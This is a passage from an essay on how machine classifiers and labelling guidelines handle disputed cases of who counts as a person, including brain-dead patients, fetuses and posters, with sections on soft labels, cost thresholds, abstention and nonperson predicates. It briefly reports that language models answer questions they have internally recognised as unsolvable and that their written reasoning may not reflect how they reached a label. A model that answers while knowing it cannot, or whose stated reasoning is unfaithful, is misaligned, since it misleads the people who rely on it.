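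The researchers then studied 350 chatbot conversations, each of which 123 people had rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Some had apparently judged the whole conversation, marking a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute the last two patterns to ambiguity in the policy, which didn't clearly cover such replies.

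The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which raters with a college education considered unsafe and those with at most a high school education considered safe. Each example is a single conversation, and the researchers warn against using group patterns to predict an individual's views.

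The method shows where annotators differ better than it shows why. An annotator who objects when a chatbot changes the subject may have found the policy unclear, or may believe that a chatbot has a duty to contradict falsehoods. Either reason would produce the same labels, and so the same fitted rule. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry, because clarifying a policy can require choosing between values.

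The paper suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. This makes sense for chatbot replies if wrongly flagging a harmless one does little harm. Applied to the word "person", the same approach would protect anything that any group considers a person, including a frozen embryo, and so would adopt one side's answer to whether an embryo is a person.

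### Few direct tests on life and death

Few studies seem to have directly tested how language models classify brain-dead patients, fetuses or patients in a vegetative state. In the study of ChatGPT's answers to relatives' questions, specialists graded the medical information, not judgments about who counts as a person.

The general results give some reason to expect such verdicts to depend on the model and the instructions. Two models that both understand the legal text and the medical facts could still disagree about a patient who meets the 2023 brain-death guideline but whose brain still regulates some hormones. A model told to read the American legal definition of death narrowly should answer that the patient is alive, while one told to follow the definition's purpose could reasonably answer that the patient is dead.

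The results don't show how often models would disagree about such patients, or which way they would lean. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer careless mistakes, but greater ability should help less where the text supports two readings. Agreement among models wouldn't show that they were right, since they learn from much of the same writing and could share its assumptions. All five models in the 2025 study strongly favored a broad reading of a rule about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", but that doesn't show whether they would count an embryo's life.

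Asking a model to define "person" would be a poor substitute for testing how it applies the word, since the shipping models could recite their charter while pursuing profit. Oesterling and colleagues likewise note that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its label. Testers would learn more by giving several models the same patients under several wordings of one policy and recording the labels. They should include undisputed patients, because wrong labels on those are mistakes rather than evidence of which definition a model applies.

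### What a longer policy can settle

The obvious response is to write a better policy. Suppose the hospital's developers consider two replacements for "Do not injure a person". Both exclude pictures, statues and dummies. Policy A defines a person as any living human organism, from fertilization until circulation permanently stops. Policy B defines a person as any human being who has been born and has not permanently lost the capacity for consciousness.

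| Case | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Life-size poster | Not a person | Not a person |
| Fetus | Person | Not a person |
| Brain-dead patient | Person | Not a person |
| Patient in a vegetative state | Person | Depends on the chance of recovery |

Either policy settles the case of the poster, which was merely ambiguous. A capable model could probably apply either one consistently to the fetus and the brain-dead patient, so the entropy would be close to zero under both. But the policies give opposite verdicts on those two cases, so the dispute is now about the definition rather than the labels, and no measure of consistency can show which policy the hospital should adopt.

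That is still an improvement, because patients' families, doctors and lawyers can read a sentence in a policy and object to it. They can also see that Policy B makes the vegetative patient's status depend on a prediction that doctors often can't make reliably.

More text won't remove every unclear case, either. Redwood's labelers had eight pages of guidance about a fairly simple concept and still disagreed about a tenth of the hardest examples. Each new clause also adds words that are themselves unclear in some cases. Both policies use "permanently", so for a patient whose heart has just stopped, the robot would first need to know whether anyone intends to restart it.

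## Turning a disputed boundary into labels and actions

Even if the hospital's staff can't agree on Policy A or Policy B, the robot still has to do something when it encounters a brain-dead patient in the corridor. Developers can often reduce how much depends on the disputed definition by changing what annotators record or how the machine uses those records. They have at least seven designs to choose from.

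| Design | How it works | Best use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed definition | Annotators apply the same written test to every case | One authority decides, for one narrow use | People reuse the labels where another definition applies |
| Separate labels for separate purposes | Each case gets one label per use | The uses need different boundaries | Someone reads the wrong label |
| Descriptive labels | Annotators record facts such as "breathing", "printed" or "22 weeks", and a later rule gives the verdict | The law may change or differs between places | Nobody recorded the fact that a new rule needs |
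| An "uncertain" category | Annotators may decline to choose | A safe default exists | Blurred images and moral disputes get the same label |
| Soft labels | The label is the share of annotators who gave each answer | Developers want to predict disagreement | Users read a share of votes as a probability |
| Abstention | The machine passes doubtful cases to a person | Someone has time to decide | The reviewers disagree too |
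| One-sided test | The test answers "not a person" or "don't know" | All sides agree about the cases it clears | It clears too few cases to be useful |

Under one fixed definition, the brain-dead patient's record might contain only "person: no", and the robot could treat the bed as furniture. With separate labels, the record could contain "legally dead: yes" and "avoid collisions: yes", and the robot would use only the collision label. Hardly anyone wants a robot to knock into a body, whatever the body's legal status, so people who disagree about death can still agree on that label. Sakr's *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons* (2025) gives the basic reason for separating the labels in its subtitle, "one word hides two meanings". The 1981 presidential commission's worry about confusion still applies, because a program that reads the wrong entry could cancel a living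 patient's medicine.

Descriptive labels record a patient's condition and leave the classification as alive or dead to a separate rule. Suppose the record lists "no brainstem reflexes", "no breath during the apnea test" and "hormone control present". A rule based on the first option in the 2023 draft statute would classify this patient as alive, and one based on the second option would say dead. The hospital could switch rules by editing one line of code, without examining anyone again. But if nobody had recorded hormone control, the first rule couldn't classify the patient. Descriptive labels also need definitions, since a label like "breathing" is useless until the guideline specifies whether a ventilator's breaths count.

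An "uncertain" category is easy to misuse because annotators may choose it both for a blurred figure and for a patient who is clearly brain-dead. Two labels, such as "can't tell" and "disputed", would separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the definition. Developers should also score the uncertain cases separately, or the labels will hide mistakes as ignore regions do.

### Keeping the annotators' votes

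*Deep learning from the crowd* (2026), which uses volunteers' classifications of galaxies, lists four ways to train on disputed labels. Developers can reduce the votes to a single label, drop or down-weight items with low agreement, train on the spread of votes, or combine single labels with spreads. Dropping a few disputed galaxies may do little harm, but a program trained without the disputed patients would have no examples of how to handle them.

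A label that keeps the spread of votes is called a soft label. If three of five annotators label a patient as dead, the soft label is 0.6. During training, the program adjusts its score *q* for "dead" to reduce the loss

L = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln (1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. A majority vote would turn the label into 1 and the loss into −ln q, which keeps falling until the program is certain that the patient is dead.

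*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of sentences, polite and impolite messages, and ambiguous pictures. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentences from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference on the others. They also brought the scores closer to the annotators' votes. The paper's summary puts this improvement at 32% on average, but the detailed figures work out at 32% for the pictures, 16% for the messages and 13% for the sentences. The programs' uncertainty matched people's disagreement more closely, but the correlation was still weak, rising from 0.13 to 0.28 for the sentences.

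Soft labels, which preserve disagreement among annotators, may help most with the most disputed cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained programs to find enthymemes, arguments that leave something unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and a majority vote tended to label these as non-enthymemes. With soft labels, the program found 71% of the implicit cases, up from 61%. The training objective also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving the disagreement.

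Soft labels work less well when each case has only a few votes, because five annotators give a poor estimate of what fifty would say. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tried showing the program one vote at a time instead. Averaged over many rounds, this gives the same loss as a soft label, because if 60% of the votes are "dead", the program sees that label 60% of the time. With five votes per picture, this method had an error score of 0.565, compared with 0.586 for soft labels (lower is better). With all the votes, the two methods did about equally well, and both clearly beat majority voting. Projects should therefore store the individual votes so that they can choose a training method later.

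Singh, Tiwari and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers "is the ground truth". That is right if the aim is to predict how people will answer. A score of 0.6 then means that about 60% of people like these annotators would call the patient dead, not that the patient has a 60% chance of being dead. The score also depends heavily on who the annotators were. For the same patient, a panel of neurologists might produce 0.9 and a panel of relatives 0.3.

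### The threshold for acting

The right threshold for acting on a score depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a figure in front of a car is a person, C_false the cost of braking needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is therefore better when

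(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless stop and a missed person are equally bad, the car should brake when the probability that a figure is a person exceeds 0.5. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed person has a loss of 999, that threshold falls to 0.001. Suppose the classifier gives a poster a 0.01 probability of being a person. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, and braking has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the car should brake even though the figure is almost certainly a picture. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

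Elkan also warns that people often measure costs from different baselines. Braking delays the passengers whether the figure is a person or a poster. If the delay costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000, failing to brake for a person costs 999 more than braking, because the car avoids the delay. Using 1,000 instead of 999 would barely change the threshold for braking. But if a collision cost only 2, the same mistake would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

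The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 1% of the figures that score 0.01 are people. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where the clinic should treat patients as ill if their chance of disease is above one third. An overconfident model gives some patients with a 40% chance of disease a score of 0.229, so the clinic misses them. The same degree of overconfidence would be much worse for the car, because it would turn a real 1% chance of a person into a score of about one in a million, and the car would drive on.

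Checking such a low threshold takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 figures that each have a 0.1% chance of being a person, about 10 will be people, but the number could easily be 5 or 16 by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested programs that either acted automatically or asked for a human review. When a wrong action was treated as being as bad as 100 reviews, a threshold chosen by its results on past data depended on a handful of errors. For one program, that threshold led to a loss of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

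### What it costs to suspect everything

If missing a person is so much worse than stopping, a car could treat every object as a possible person. In *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021) considered this for a car whose lidar groups nearby points into objects without distinguishing poles from people. They rejected it as "overly conservative driving that is highly impractical", though they didn't measure how much it would hinder driving.

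We can make a rough estimate from their other data, which record how fast a human driver went on a university campus with different numbers of people in view.

| People in view | Shared spaces | Regular roads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 14.7 km/h | 20.0 km/h |
| 3–5 | 13.0 km/h | 19.7 km/h |
| 6–8 | 11.1 km/h | 18.2 km/h |
| 9 or more | 8.5 km/h | 18.8 km/h |

A car that followed these averages and counted nine trees and lampposts as people would take 73% longer to cross an empty shared space, but only about 6% longer on a regular road. Jiang and colleagues also slowed their simulated car for people beside its path. In their example, someone 3 metres to the side counts as someone 9 metres ahead, so a car that treated every object as a possible person would slow down for every lamppost near the curb.

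A car that often brakes hard for nothing drives more slowly and may also cause a crash behind it. C_false should include both effects, which could raise the threshold well above 0.001.

### Right on average and wrong in every place

The formula treats *p* as the chance that something is true. A disputed definition breaks this assumption, even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a company trains a classifier on the records of patients who all have the same test results. The law counts 60% of them as dead and 40% as alive, depending on where they were, but the records don't include the place. The classifier can do no better than give every patient a score of 0.6 for "legally dead". That score matches the overall proportion, but it is wrong for every patient, because the right answer in any one place is either 1 or 0. It is 0.4 too low where the law counts the patient as dead and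 0.6 too high where the law counts the patient as alive. Collecting more records without the place would not correct these errors.

Guarantees about accuracy have a similar problem. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) studied a method that returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one, for example, 90% of the time. When one class was rare, the method could meet its guarantee by covering 96% of the common cases and under 1% of the rare ones. Giving each class its own guarantee raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets.

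The company can fix its classifier in much the same way, by adding the patient's jurisdiction to the record. The score then becomes 1 in some places and 0 in others. Where the law also depends on religious objections or a signed form, as in New Jersey or Japan, the record must include those facts too.

Suppose every record comes from one city, and 60% of the annotators call the patient dead because they think a person's life ends when consciousness is permanently lost. The other 40% call the patient alive because the body is still a living organism. No missing fact would bring the score to 1 or 0. If the developers added a column for each annotator's moral view, the classifier might predict every label correctly, but the hospital would still have to choose which view to use.

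Putting 0.4 into the cost formula as the chance that the patient is alive would be a mistake, because the patient won't turn out to be alive four times in ten. The two groups also disagree about the costs, since people who consider the patient dead see little harm in a "missed person". Some philosophers recommend that someone torn between moral views give each a probability and weigh the stakes accordingly. That is reasonable for one person's doubts, but the vote split doesn't measure doubt, since it could be 60 to 40 even if every annotator were completely certain.

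### Passing the case to someone else

Abstention usually works with two thresholds. In the system that Muric and Minton (2026) describe in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, the program answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a human reviewer. The thresholds can come from the same costs as before, plus the cost of a review, C_review. For a score *p*, answering "no" costs p × C_miss on average, and answering "yes" costs (1 − p) × C_false. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses this comparison for medical decisions. A review is cheapest when *p* lies between

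C_review / C_miss and 1 − C_review / C_false.

Suppose the hospital robot's two kinds of error carry penalties of 1 and 999, and asking a nurse carries a penalty of 0.5. The robot should then ask about any figure that scores between about 0.0005 and 0.5, including the poster at 0.01. If the penalty for asking is 0.999 or more, this range disappears and the single threshold of 0.001 applies again. A car is roughly in this position, because it would have to brake before anyone could answer.

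This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal add a rate of human error, which is more realistic when a tired nurse is reviewing a blurred image. But an error rate requires a correct answer to compare with. When a neurologist and a patient's sister give different answers about a brain-dead patient, neither has necessarily made an error in this sense. Passing the case to a reviewer only determines who decides, so the developers should choose someone who has the authority to decide as well as the ability to judge the image. They also need to choose what the robot does while it waits, because if it keeps moving, it is already acting on one of the answers.

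Language models may not abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer, including questions that depend on personal views. Larger models did hardly any better, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could represent internally that a problem was unsolvable and still give an answer. Those models are now old, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that models trained to abstain improved mostly by answering better, not by choosing better when to abstain. A developer who needs a model to hand over disputed patients should therefore test that behavior directly, and could put the handover rule in ordinary software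 outside the model.

### Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate

Some tests are useful because they can be wrong in only one direction. The hospital could use a depth sensor to clear any figure less than a centimetre thick. A working sensor would clear posters but never a patient. It would not clear mannequins, so the robot would still stop for them, which does little harm.

A powerful AI trying to predict people accurately might build models of them so detailed that the models were persons. It could then create and delete huge numbers of persons just by considering hypotheses. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008) suggests first checking each model with a program that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 would show that the model was not a person, so the AI could safely run it. The AI could use several such programs, and a 0 from any of them would be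 enough.

A nonperson predicate is attractive because developers could use it to recognize some things that are not persons without having a complete definition of a person. Yudkowsky admitted to having only trivial tests of this kind. *Nonperson predicate*, a later entry by Yudkowsky (2015), gives a useless example: "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person".

A useful test would have to clear complicated programs, including some that predict human behavior well. Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists several reasons why this is hard:

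- The test needs at least one condition that every person must meet, and people don't agree on one.
- An AI looking for the most accurate permitted model might find a loophole. A simulation of gravity seems harmless, for example, but a large enough system of moving bodies could in principle act as a computer that runs a person.
- Analyzing a suspicious program in enough detail might itself create a person, as a comment on the entry points out.

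The entry also records a critic's argument that a capable AI could manage without a formal test, because it could avoid the worst cases with a rough understanding of Yudkowsky's views and ask about marginal ones. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might have to simulate people to understand his views well enough. The critic's suggestion seems sensible for systems that make only moderately detailed predictions, but neither side could show how much understanding is enough.

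Another objection is that personhood may come in degrees. A commenter on the 2008 essay cared less about a dog than about a human, and less about a fly than about a dog. If personhood does come in degrees, a test with only two answers needs a cut-off, and people dispute where it should be. A defender of the test could set it very low, but the test would then clear even fewer programs.

Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness as necessary conditions for personhood. These could supply such a test, since anything that lacked one of them would not be a person. Ward finds the evidence that language models meet these conditions inconclusive. In a hospital, newborns and many patients in a vegetative state would count as nonpersons under the same conditions, which most people would reject. The depth sensor avoids this problem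 because all sides agree that flat things are not persons, but any test that classified a brain-dead patient as a nonperson would have to adopt one side's definition.

### Treating doubtful cases as persons

A developer who can't rule out that something is a person could always protect it, just as a hunter who sees a bush move shouldn't shoot just because the cause is probably a deer. Protecting something that isn't a person usually wastes some time or money, while failing to protect a person may kill them, so even a small chance that something is a person is a good reason for caution. As Arbital's entry points out, not knowing whether something is a person doesn't entitle anyone to conclude that it isn't. The argument is attractive for disputed definitions because each side only has to admit that it could be wrong.

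This argument is very strong for the robot, because stopping for a few seconds beside a brain-dead patient has almost no downside. Even people who are certain the patient is dead can accept it.

The main objection is that caution isn't neutral when it harms people whose personhood nobody doubts. If the law protects a fetus as a possible person, a woman may have to continue a pregnancy that she doesn't want or that endangers her health. If doctors treat a brain-dead donor as possibly alive, people waiting for organs may die.

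Suppose a donor's organs would save two people. If every death counts equally, surgeons should take the organs even from a donor who is certainly alive, because at most one person dies if they take them and two die if they don't. Almost everyone would find that appalling, because killing someone seems much worse than failing to save someone. If killing is 100 times as bad, protecting a dead donor does 2 units of harm, and taking a living donor's organs does 100 − 2 = 98 units more harm than protecting the donor would. The formula then tells surgeons to protect the donor when the probability that the donor is alive is above 2/(2 + 98), or 0.02. The factor of 100 is a moral judgment and can't be derived from the formula.

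Defenders of caution can reasonably reply that the waiting patients have no right to another person's organs, so protecting the donor takes nothing that belongs to them. But a similar principle, Thomson's argument that a fetus has no right to use the woman's body, counts against caution in pregnancy. Opponents of abortion can answer that the fetus would lose its whole life, while the woman usually wouldn't lose hers, and that she may have special duties to it. Both sides are then arguing about what people owe one another, which the rule "when in doubt, protect" doesn't settle.

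### What a guideline should record

Whichever design the developers choose, later users need to know what the labels were for and who stood behind them. The entries for the robot's "avoid collisions" label might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep the robot from hitting people. Staff must not use the label to record deaths or decide treatment. |
| Authority | The hospital's safety committee, after consulting clinicians and patients' families. |
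| Date | December 2026, with a review every year and after any relevant change in the law. |
| Excluded cases | Posters, screen images and statues. Test dummies are not excluded. |
| Appeals | The nurse in charge decides at once, and the ethics committee hears lasting disagreements. |

Recording the purpose matters most when someone wants to reuse the labels. Without it, a records program that found "avoid collisions: yes" might classify a dead patient as alive. Recording the authority helps prevent disputes like the one in Nevada over whose medical standards counted. The date matters because definitions change. For instance, hospitals that label donors under the rules for restarting circulation will need to check those labels against the new national policy.

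The list of excluded cases should give a reason for each and mark those the committee settled by choice rather than by evidence. A reader could then see that nobody disputes excluding the poster, but that some members wanted a different answer for the brain-dead patient.

Whoever hears an appeal must be able to stop the machine's action immediately and change the label afterwards, because a family may object to a relative's label while the machine is still acting on it.
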